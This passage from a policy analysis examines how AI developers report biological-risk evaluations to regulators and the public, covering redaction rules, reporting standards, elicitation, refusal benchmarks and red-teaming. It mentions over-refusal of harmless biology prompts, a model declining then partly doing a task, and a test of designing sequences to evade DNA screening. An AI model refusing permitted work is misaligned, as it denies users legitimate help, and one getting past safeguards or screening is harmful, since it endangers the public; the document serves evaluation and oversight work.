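The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta declined, and companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise to prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for each model whose capabilities could pose a systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. They give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

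The Model Report must contain much of what a public summary can leave out. The developer provides all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, explains how testers ran and scored each evaluation and elicited the model's abilities, and compares the scores with human baselines where these exist. For each relevant evaluation, it supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The risks that every signatory must assess include chemical and biological weapons.

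The yoghurt company would therefore have to explain in its Model Report that the model had a literature search tool and ten attempts at each question, and that it outscored the dairy technicians. The company would attach at least five of the questions with the model's answers. An official could then judge whether the questions were hard and whether the answers would have helped anyone, which they could not do from a score of 65% alone.

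Signatories may not redact the copy they give the AI Office, except where national security laws that apply to them require it. If the US government classified part of a biological test, for example, an American company might be unable to send that part to the AI Office. But a company may not withhold a passage from the office just because it considers the passage dangerous, though in California that can be enough to justify a redaction.

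The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately supplies an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead. So officials sometimes receive the full evidence about three weeks after customers get the model. Signatories also give the AI Office unredacted copies of their safety frameworks.

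The duty to publish is weaker. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but the developer may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer need not publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process.

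Unlike SB 53's rules for redactions, the Code does not require developers to mark or justify each removal. A reader who knows about the Code can infer that the AI Office has a fuller version, but may not be able to tell what the summary omits.

A signatory that releases the same model in California and Europe could redact a paragraph from its system card under SB 53 and give the complete results to the AI Office. California would have no routine way to see those results, even if the company were based in San Francisco.

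### CAISI and UK AISI: access to the model

The American and British institutes mainly receive access to models, which they test themselves. In August 2024 the US institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. UK AISI also tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and both arrangements are voluntary.

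An agency can learn more from direct access to a model than from a document. Its staff can try prompts that the developer never considered and discover abilities that the developer missed. But their tests may be entirely different from those behind the developer's public claims. UK AISI, for example, could learn something useful about a model without ever seeing the questions, attempts and tools behind a developer's claim. To check that claim, it would also need the developer's test material.

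Companies sometimes supply such material. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) that both institutes had tested the model before release and would also receive a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report, an internal document on the model's dangerous abilities. That copy would be close to a confidential annex. Outsiders know about it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and they cannot see which passages Anthropic redacted. They cannot assume that other companies share such copies, or that Anthropic does so for every model.

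SB 53 may require a large developer to mention some of this testing, because the developer's transparency report must summarize the extent to which "third-party evaluators" were involved in its risk assessments. The act does not define the term, but it plausibly covers a government institute that tests a model for the developer's assessment. The developer would then have to describe the institute's involvement, but not the documents it had sent to the institute. If the institute tested the model separately and the developer did not use the results, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

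An institute can also have access to a model for weeks before any public report exists. Under SB 53, giving a third party access to a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so it does not trigger the duty to publish.

### The federal review under the June 2026 order

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, participation is voluntary and the stated aim is to improve the models' security. The White House had finalized a framework for the reviews by the beginning of August, but as of 10 September 2026 it had not published the framework or said when it would.

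Without the framework, outsiders do not know what standards the government asks companies to meet, whether companies hand over their own biological test results along with the model, or whether the reviewers test for biological risk at all. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for government review and called the process "productive". The public knows that at least one review took place, but not what OpenAI supplied or what the government found. Another company could go through the same review without disclosing it.

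California's SB 53 may require a large developer to disclose the federal review if it used the review in its own risk assessment, because the law requires a summary of the role of third-party evaluators. The developer might still redact the reference on national security grounds, or argue that a contract with a federal agency forbids disclosure. Whether any developer has such a contract for these reviews is unknown.

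The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has written to the White House asking it to release the framework. The government may have good reason to keep particular biological tests secret. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the basic terms of the review, such as which documents a company submits and whether it may redact them. The White House could publish those terms without revealing any test questions.

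### Which channels supply an annex

| Channel | Material sent | Timing | Recipient | Does it contain what the public report withholds? | Must the public report mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Cal OES | Not required | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule | DIGIT | Not required | No |
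| EU Code of Practice | Full Model Report | By the time the model enters the EU market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Yes, except where national security law requires redaction | No express duty, but any public version is a summary of the full report |
| Voluntary testing by the institutes | Access to the model, sometimes with company documents | Often before release | CAISI and UK AISI | Varies, and usually unknown | SB 53 may require a summary of the institute's involvement |
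| Federal review under the June 2026 order | Access to the model; any documents are unknown | Up to 30 days before release | US federal government | Unknown | Not under the federal review; SB 53 may require it |

Of these channels, only the EU's is designed to supply a true annex. The AI Office receives the full version of the report that the public sees in summary, including the elicitation methods and sample answers an expert would need to check a biological claim. This applies only to models that signatories of the Code place on the EU market.

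California and New York receive internal-use summaries rather than unredacted system cards. Even an official who had read every summary could not verify the redacted parts of a system card, unless the developer had volunteered the same material. New York could change this by regulation. Cal OES has no comparable power, so California would probably need a new statute.

Outsiders cannot establish what CAISI, UK AISI and the federal reviewers routinely receive. Anthropic's account of its capabilities report suggests that some of this material would count as an annex, and other companies may supply as much without saying so. A developer could settle the question for its own models by adding a sentence to each system card saying whether a government body had received the unredacted biology results.

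## Which biological details are withheld, and for what reasons

Some of the biological details that developers withhold are more dangerous than others. A paragraph may contain both a pathogen's name and the average score of five laboratory technicians, but only the name could help an attacker. Judging a redaction requires asking what it removed and what readers lose without it.

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief on reporting tiers gives its member companies' preliminary views on what to withhold. As of September 2026, the Forum listed no newer version. The table below shows how the brief divides the contents of an evaluation among three levels of disclosure. Private details go only to those responsible for the model's safety and sometimes to government agencies. The brief recommends sharing a detail more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so will create no hazard.

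| Part of the evaluation | Public | Trusted networks | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Research question and broad field | Full description | Most of it, if the threat is very severe |
| Test questions | One example without hazardous details; public benchmarks in full | Methods behind tests built in-house | Private question sets |
| Elicitation | Perhaps hours spent or general principles | Outline of the methods | Finer detail, in some cases |
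| Scores | Accuracy and overall risk level | Detailed interpretation | |
| Human baselines | Participants' expertise and performance | | |
| Weaknesses found in testing | Possibly, once the developer has fixed them | That a weakness exists, without the model or method | The specific weakness |
| Uplift studies | Type of study, participants and main findings | Detailed methods | Detailed methods, in some cases |

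The brief has no separate category for the model's answers or for the workings of its safeguards.

### What the test asked and what the model answered

A threat model describes who might attack, by what route, and which of the AI model's abilities would help them. A complete threat model is close to an attack plan, because it identifies the steps an attacker would find hardest. But without any threat model, readers cannot tell how relevant a test is to the danger. For instance, a high score on diagnosing failed virus cultures is weak evidence about chemical weapons. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state only the type of attacker, the route of misuse and the abilities of concern, which developers can describe in general terms.

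A developer that reported its model's unusual knowledge of a particular pathogen would be suggesting that pathogen to anyone who wanted to cause harm but had not yet chosen an agent. Without the name, however, a reader may be unable to tell whether the testers used a serious agent or an easy stand-in. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates publicly available tests from private ones whose tasks "directly map to harmful biological agents" or to deliberate proxies for them. Readers learn that the private tests are closer to the real danger, but not which agents they involve. A developer could also disclose how many of the tasks used a proxy, at little risk.

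Publishing a full set of test questions creates the attention hazard described earlier. But if the developer keeps every question private, outsiders can't check whether the questions are ambiguous, too easy or irrelevant.

The model's answers can be the most dangerous item, since a correct answer to a question about a dangerous procedure is a set of instructions. McCaslin and colleagues' examples of information hazards are detailed help with acquiring a weapon or with a critical part of an attack, and detailed information about specific pathogens that is not widely known. A good answer could contain all of these. But if the answers are withheld, readers have to trust the grader, who may have given full marks to something too vague to use in a laboratory.

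### How a redacted question can still be informative

The made-up test question from McCaslin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, asks for a laboratory protocol for altering a pathogen. The redactions hide the pathogen and the trait to be altered, but not the four things the answer must cover, which include safety precautions and a way to check that the procedure worked. The assumed type of laboratory, a high-containment one with standard equipment, is also left visible.

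In the sample answer, one note replaces 600 words of protocol covering four steps, and a second replaces about 450 words covering three containment procedures. Each item averages roughly 150 words, which shows that the model attempted detailed instructions rather than generalities. A closing line describes this level of technical detail as typical of the test.

The reader still cannot check whether the 600-word answer was correct. Its length is poor evidence, because a language model can write 600 confident words about almost anything. Knowing who graded the answer, their qualifications and how often graders disagreed would help the reader and be of little use to an attacker.

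### Scores and human baselines

An attacker learns little from an overall score except which model to choose. A breakdown by topic is more dangerous because it shows which tasks to bring to the model. Readers who get no score have only the developer's conclusion, and cannot tell whether the model fell far short of the threshold or narrowly missed it.

Readers also need a human baseline to interpret a score. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether a model can troubleshoot complex laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. Without that figure, a reader might think a model that scored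 40% had done badly.

The Forum thinks that publishing human performance "likely would not exacerbate risks", and it is hard to think of a case where it would. Sometimes there is no human baseline to publish. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a company explains that its test covered knowledge under US export controls. Recruiting experts would have meant checking their legal status and waiting six to twelve months for approvals, so the company did without them. That explanation is useful because readers can see that the company considered a baseline and why it gave up.

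### Elicitation, red-teaming and safeguards

Like the Forum, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, is cautious about publishing elicitation methods. It treats some work on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, rather than just testing them, "could be sensitive to share". In practice, testing and elicitation overlap, because finding out the most a model can do requires the strongest elicitation methods testers can find.

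Red-team findings raise a similar problem. If a microbiologist finds wording that gets past a model's safeguards, anyone can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. But if the developer withholds everything about the finding, readers can't tell whether it took the microbiologist ten minutes or ten weeks. The Forum suggests that developers could share the details more widely after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months. A delay is sensible, but a fix may be incomplete, and another company's model may have the same weakness.

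Details of the safeguards can also help someone evade them. For example, a list of the words that a filter blocks shows which words to avoid. But readers still need to know which safeguards were on during a test. McCaslin and colleagues show how to report this safely in an invented passage about a company that worked for 240 person-hours over six weeks, trying 47 techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training, 39 for evading its filters and three for recovering knowledge the company had tried to remove. Readers can judge the effort from these figures, and the passage doesn't reveal any of the techniques.

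### The design of uplift studies

The Forum recommends that developers share the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keep them private. This is the hardest of its recommendations to defend, though a study design can be hazardous because it may divide a dangerous process into tasks, and the results may show where a novice gains most from a model.

But uplift studies are also the best evidence available. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls them "substantially more informative than typical benchmarking" for understanding real risk. Readers who see only the headline result don't know how long participants had, whether the task resembled the real one, or whether the study was large enough to detect an effect.

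The hazard of disclosing a test procedure depends largely on the task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who run or publish studies on weapons development may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. They therefore often use harmless proxies, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A developer that used a proxy has much less reason to keep the procedure secret, though it may still want to hide why it chose that proxy.

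Researchers already publish uplift studies. NTI cites a randomized trial that found no statistically significant benefit, as of mid-2025, from language models for novices doing hands-on laboratory tasks. It also cites other work that found a substantial benefit for biology done on a computer. A blanket rule against publishing methods would make it hard to see why those results differ. McCaslin and colleagues, who interviewed people who had run uplift studies, recommend disclosing as much about the task's design as information hazards allow, including how the researchers chose the task and whether they consulted specialists. Their recommendation seems better than the Forum's general rule.

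### Reasons other than biological danger

Developers also withhold biological details for reasons unrelated to weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which predates SB 53, states that its unredacted version contains more detail on sensitive content such as proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses the company was still refining.

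Under SB 53, the first kind of content might qualify as a trade secret, and the second fits the public safety ground. The third, unfinished analysis, fits none of the statute's grounds for redaction. It may mislead readers or embarrass the company, but that does not make it a danger to the public. A company that wants to keep such an analysis private would do better to leave it out of its summary than to redact it.

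Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company also redacts details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with from its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. Training methods are a plausible trade secret, but redacting partners' names is harder to justify under SB 53. According to a legal commentary by Martinez (2025), developers often have confidentiality agreements with the outside companies that help them build and test models. Such agreements are not one of the statute's grounds for redaction, and the trade secret ground covers "the frontier developer's trade secrets", which would not obviously include a supplier's. A developer might still have a safety reason to withhold the name of a small biosecurity firm that stores hazardous test material.

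These redactions need not meet SB 53's standard, because Anthropic says it deals with such laws in separate compliance documents. Stating the reason for a redaction is still useful. One entry in the contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy reads only "Appendix redacted", so a reader can't tell from it whether the appendix dealt with pathogens, computer security or a business partner.

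SB 53's cybersecurity ground for redaction protects the developer's own systems, so it would cover details of how a company prevents model theft. It fits less well for prompts that get past a biology filter, because using one doesn't involve breaking into a system. Public safety is a more natural ground for withholding those prompts.

Another reason is to keep test questions out of training data. If a developer publishes its questions, later models may train on them and score well from memory, which ruins the test. SecureBio intended the answers to its virology questions to be impossible to find online, according to Ho and Berg. Test designers can also add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the test and exclude it from training data. The string protects a test only if developers filter for it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format,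 asks evaluators to state whether they used one.

SB 53 does not list training-data contamination as a ground for redaction. A developer could argue that its question set is a trade secret, or that a contaminated test endangers the public because it may no longer detect a dangerous model. Both arguments are reasonable for withholding the full set of questions, but neither would justify withholding the number of questions or the model's score.

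Companies may also withhold details to save time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on independent reviews inside AI companies, notes that a summary may take less work to prepare and check for sensitive information than a detailed report. A safety team nearing a release date may cut a page because nobody has had time to decide which lines are safe to publish. That is understandable, but SB 53 doesn't permit redactions for lack of time.

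Some reasons for withholding details also expire sooner than others. A developer could publish test questions after retiring the test, or describe a weakness after fixing it, but instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. If a developer gave the reason for each redaction, readers would know which ones to ask about again in a year.

### The argument over how much to publish

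The strongest argument for withholding more is that attackers can combine details from several reports. Suppose one yoghurt company reveals that a literature search tool improves its model's answers, a second that ten attempts work much better than one, and a third that models are best at diagnosing contaminated starter cultures. Each report reveals little, but someone who reads all three knows which tool to use, how many times to ask and what to ask about. A company can't prevent this by checking its own report, because it doesn't know what the others will publish next year.

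A report can be useful to an attacker without containing a protocol. An attacker who learns that models help a great deal with one stage of a process and hardly at all with another could use a model for the first and look for human help with the second. A developer that has been too secretive can also publish more later, but it cannot take back a published detail that proves dangerous.

Secrecy can also cause irreversible mistakes. If a developer releases a model's weights, the files needed to run it, because of a weak test, it cannot recall them. The main argument for publishing more is that outsiders find weaknesses in a developer's tests that the developer missed or had little reason to look for.

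Ho and Berg found a weakness in ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory troubleshooting. Its designers inserted errors into public protocols and asked models to spot them. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what a high score indicates about the danger. Ho and Berg could raise this objection because the designers had published their method. They could not examine most of the companies' unpublished tests this way, and they conclude that readers have to take those largely on trust.

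Trust is harder to justify when the company has an interest in the result. Ho and Berg point out that developers may have an incentive to test or report too little, because evidence of danger leads to extra safety requirements. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) gives an early example of incomplete reporting. Anthropic had found "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but had not fully reported the methods or the statistical significance, so outsiders could not tell whether the small effect was real or due to chance.

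Openness also helps evaluators learn from each other. The Forum accepts this, and its trusted networks are partly meant to provide that benefit without the risk. Developers inside these networks can compare methods, but a university group outside them may spend a year building a test that a company has already tried and abandoned.

Detailed public criticism can also support a developer's conclusions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably did not meet the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. But it said the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for stronger models, and recommended more tests with human participants.

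Ho and Berg accept that developers have valid reasons to keep some details secret, but they object that system cards also omit important details that seem harmless. Both arguments are more useful when applied to one item at a time, since neither determines how much of a whole report to publish.

### Applying the arguments to scores

The case for withholding an overall score is weak. An attacker could compare companies' scores to pick the most capable model, but could learn much the same by trying several models for an afternoon. The case for withholding scores by topic is much stronger, particularly where the model did well. If a test covers only one narrow topic, its overall score is also a topic score, so the developer could publish the number but describe the test in more general terms.

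The system card for Claude Opus 4 leaves out information that readers need to interpret one of its risk thresholds. Ho and Berg examined Anthropic's trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set one of its thresholds for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet, and gave that baseline as 25%. This puts the threshold at 125%, which is impossible if the highest score is 100%. The threshold might make sense on a scale that goes higher, but Anthropic specified neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme. The marking scheme may well have contained hazardous details, but the highest possible score could hardly have been dangerous to publish.

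Under SB 53, a developer would struggle to show that redacting an overall score, its range or the human baseline was "necessary" for public safety, but it could make that case for redacting a list of the topics on which its model did best.

### Applying the arguments to elicitation methods

Whether to withhold details of elicitation is harder to decide. McCaslin and colleagues use invented results to illustrate why these details matter. A model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools. It scores 63.7% when it is also allowed more computation and the best of five answers is counted. Human experts average 62% on the same test. If a company published only the first figure, readers would think the model was well below expert level, even though a determined user could raise it to that level.

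Publishing all three scores with these brief descriptions would reveal little of use to attackers, who already know that they can ask a question five times. The prompts, the scaffolding software and any fine-tuning data would be much more useful to them, so a developer has a good safety reason to withhold these.

Sometimes a score is safe to publish but the explanation for it is hazardous. In the same invented report, the model's best run reaches 68.8%. The company explains that the testers framed the prompt slightly differently, names the kind of framing, and adds that the extra correct answers were concentrated in the two most concerning subject areas. Readers should have the score, because one very good run may matter more than the average. But an attacker could learn from the explanation how to ask and get a hint of what to ask about. The company could instead say only that a change in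 the prompt produced the result.

Publishing the hours spent, as the Forum suggests, is better than nothing, but testers can spend 240 hours on methods that don't work. Listing the standard methods and how much each raised the score would be more informative. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an older proposal, goes further. It includes details of scaffolding and fine-tuning among the biosecurity information that developers could report, under a scheme that reserves some information for governments.

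When a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it, so publishing a fine-tuning recipe is more dangerous than it would be for a model the developer controls. But outsiders also have more need to know how hard the testers tried to improve its performance, since users will keep improving it after release and the developer cannot withdraw it. This strengthens the case for withholding the recipe itself while publishing how much it raised the model's score.

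## What outside researchers can still check

Outside researchers can test parts of a company's biological safety claim without seeing what it withheld. Some checks need only the published report, while others need access to the released model. How much researchers can check depends on what the company disclosed and how much its safeguards block.

### How STREAM grades a model report

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM partly as a checklist that outsiders can use to grade how well a company has reported its ChemBio benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

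| Group | Criteria | What a reader should find, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of misuse the test relates to, and which scores would be worrying |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format and who graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the company tested, and with which safeguards on |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or highest score, with a margin of error |
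| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why the company made no such comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The company's conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it |

Most criteria have a minimum requirement and a fuller one. If the yoghurt company took its 80 questions from a longer test of 200, it meets the minimum by stating that the model answered 80 questions. To meet the fuller requirement, it must also state that the original test had 200 questions and explain how it chose the 80. A report earns 1 point for a criterion if it contains the minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it contains only the minimum, and 0 if it lacks the minimum.

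But if the company never mentions the other 120 questions, a grader will assume that the test had 80 and award the full point. McCaslin and colleagues accept that graders often can't see such failures. A high STREAM score therefore doesn't rule out unmarked omissions.

Graders count only what is in the model report. If human scores for a benchmark appear only in the benchmark's own paper, the company gets no credit for them. This is strict, but it spares readers from hunting through other papers. A company can still earn credit for a sensitive detail it withheld if an independent party has seen the detail and attests to it.

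McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They included a half point to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

STREAM scores how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are or how safe the model is. A company with excellent secret tests would get almost no marks, even though one that described a useless test perfectly could get full marks. The current version covers only benchmarks, so it is little help in judging how well a company has reported its red-team exercises or uplift studies.

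### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses STREAM to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't writing to its criteria. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about biology to grade.

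For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately and noted the passages behind each judgement, but only one did the initial grading for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements and voted on the few they couldn't resolve. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the grades. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could reach different grades using the same criteria.

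The study counts 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because it merges criteria that are alternatives to each other. For instance, STREAM has separate criteria for tests graded by people and tests graded automatically. The totals below vary because not every criterion applies to every test.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, in OpenAI's open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
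| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks (best result in the report) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test, and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge called WMDP (joint best results in the report) | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues also recorded the best grade that any test in any report achieved on each criterion. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one company, including eight in full. No company met the other seven, even partly. Companies could therefore fill many of the gaps in their reports by copying one another. For the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, Google DeepMind reported a margin of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse, and neither detail would help an attacker.

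The seven unmet criteria include giving an example question and describing elicitation in full. Security concerns may explain both gaps, but developers can publish a redacted example question, as OpenAI did in an earlier study of biological threats.

No company had clearly stated what results would have changed its conclusion, an omission that is harder to explain by the danger of disclosure. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company will raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One is that novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model, and another is that testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. A reader with those figures can check whether the company followed its own rule. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but it hadn't said how it would combine the results into a higher or lower rating.

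Reed and colleagues published the study in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and the three companies have since released several newer models. They thought reports seemed to be getting more detailed, and they recommended grading later ones. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of a newer report, so it is unclear how many of the seven gaps remain.

### How a disclosed format revealed a difference between models

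OpenAI's report on o3 lists the same score on the Virology Capabilities Test, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor, o1. OpenAI disclosed that it used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. o3 may therefore be better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments despite the equal scores.

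A question might list several possible reasons why a batch of yoghurt failed to set. In the single-answer format, only one is correct, and a model can find it by ruling out the others. In the harder format, any number might be correct, so the model has to judge each one.

When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
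| One correct answer (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% | None |
| All correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% | 9 percentage points |

Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, where a better model can no longer score higher. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy. SecureBio's recommended method came out only after the o3 report, so OpenAI probably could not have followed it.

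Outsiders could interpret the results because OpenAI had named the test, the format and both scores. Without the format, they would have seen o3 score 59% in one place and 44% in another, and couldn't have told whether the gap came from a mistake, more effort by one team, or different questions. OpenAI revealed nothing dangerous by disclosing the format.

The format also affects comparisons with people. Experts averaged 22.1% on the harder format, where o3 scored 44%, about twice as high. Comparing the experts' score with o3's 59% on the easier format would exaggerate the model's lead.

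### Adding the missing human scores

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better than its predecessors but not whether it was close to expert level.

Reed and colleagues found human scores on the same six tests in other published papers and added them to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the human experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are not directly comparable, because the experts took a harder format than Gemini did. Even so, a reader of the new chart would take the model's abilities much more seriously than a reader of Google's original.

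The researchers needed only human scores that others had already published to do this, not access to the model. They couldn't have done the same for a company's private test.

### Which claims outsiders can check

| Claim in a model report | How an outsider can check it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The results support the company's conclusion | Read the report | Missing thresholds, score ranges or human scores |
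| The model got a certain score on a published benchmark | Run the benchmark again | Refusals, and differences in version or method |
| The released model refuses dangerous requests | Send it some | Companies change their safeguards over time |
| The model got a certain score on a private test | Not possible without the company's help | Only the company and its partners have the questions |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | An outsider can disprove this with a higher score, but can't confirm it | Safeguards and undisclosed methods |

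### Checks that need only the report

A careful reader can still spot missing information. For example, one of the thresholds in the Claude Opus 4 report is unclear because the report does not state the score range. A reader can also judge whether a test was large enough to support the claim based on it. Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge in the same report had 33 questions. If all counted equally, each was worth about three percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models would mean little.

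But as Reed and colleagues point out, a reader can't tell whether those 33 questions tested the model's recall of facts or its ability to plan. One redacted example would have made this much clearer.

Outside researchers also can't tell from the report whether a company ran ten tests and reported only the four most reassuring, because the numbers in a selective report can all be correct and consistent with one another.

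### Running a published benchmark again

Benchmarks are the easiest tests for an outsider to repeat. In June 2025, Ho and Berg estimated that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Companies most often used the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP. The leading models already scored close to the maximum on LAB-Bench and WMDP, so an outsider who confirmed those scores might learn little about how two strong models differed.

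Safeguards are a bigger obstacle, because a company may test its model with them off, while outsiders usually get the released version with them on. When SecureBio tested models on a benchmark about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, according to SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5.

No way of scoring these refusals is satisfactory. Counting them as wrong answers makes a capable model look weak, but if testers ignore them, they measure the model only on the questions it answered, which for Opus 4 was less than a tenth of the benchmark. The choice can change which model ranks first. In BioSecBench-Function, a benchmark of biological data analysis from the software company LatchBio, Anthropic's Opus 5 led on one measure with 50.3%, but xAI's Grok 4.6 led with 44.1% when refusals counted as failures.

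Testers learn much more when a company removes a model's safeguards for them. In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio two early versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters off. SecureBio ran its knowledge benchmarks on the later version, which refused no questions on the Virology Capabilities Test and only 0.1% of those on the pathogen benchmark. It scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than every human expert who had taken it.

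Turning off the filters wasn't always enough, because developers also train the model itself to refuse. GPT-5.5 still refused so many of SecureBio's protein-design tasks that the testers could draw few conclusions from the rest. For its next flagship model, OpenAI also supplied a version without the trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task that required the model to design genetic sequences that would get past DNA sellers' screening. The version without refusals did better than any model SecureBio had tested, though by a method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for release refused the task, so a researcher with ordinary access would have learned nothing about the model's ability to do it.

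Outside researchers may also get a different score from the company's because they tested a different version of the model. Companies often test an early copy and then keep training it before release. STREAM therefore recommends that companies identify the version behind each result and, if they tested only an earlier one, estimate how its abilities differ from those of the released model.

### Testing what the released model refuses

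Outsiders can more easily check a company's claims about refusals, because the model they need to test is the released one, with its safeguards on. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers this way.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them when they come from ordinary users. Of these, 249 seek the most dangerous information and 149 concern research that could be misused but that verified scientists may need. Models should answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology and basic questions about risky subjects. The researchers sent every prompt to each model ten times. Unless the company's own system flagged a refusal, three other AI models generally voted on whether the reply contained what the user asked for.

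A reply that began with a warning and then gave the information therefore counted as an answer. The rule is sensible because models don't always stop after refusing. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 decline a task, then complete part of it while offering a supposedly safer alternative.

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the dangerous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. But Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, whereas most models answered more than 98%. A test without harmless prompts would give a perfect score to a model that refused to discuss biology at all. *RefusalBench* (2026), a separate study of 19 models, similarly argues that ranking models by refusal rate alone is misleading.

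Marshall and colleagues also found an industry-wide weakness. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one topic, whose name the researchers withheld for safety. That topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Developers can request access to BioTIER and fix the problem, but ordinary readers have to trust the finding, much as they have to trust a company's private tests.

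Refusal rates can change quickly. The researchers tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | In July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 45% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Google appears to have added a filter outside the Gemini model. None of Gemini's refusals came from such a filter in May, but almost all did in July. The change barely affected Gemini's answers to harmless prompts.

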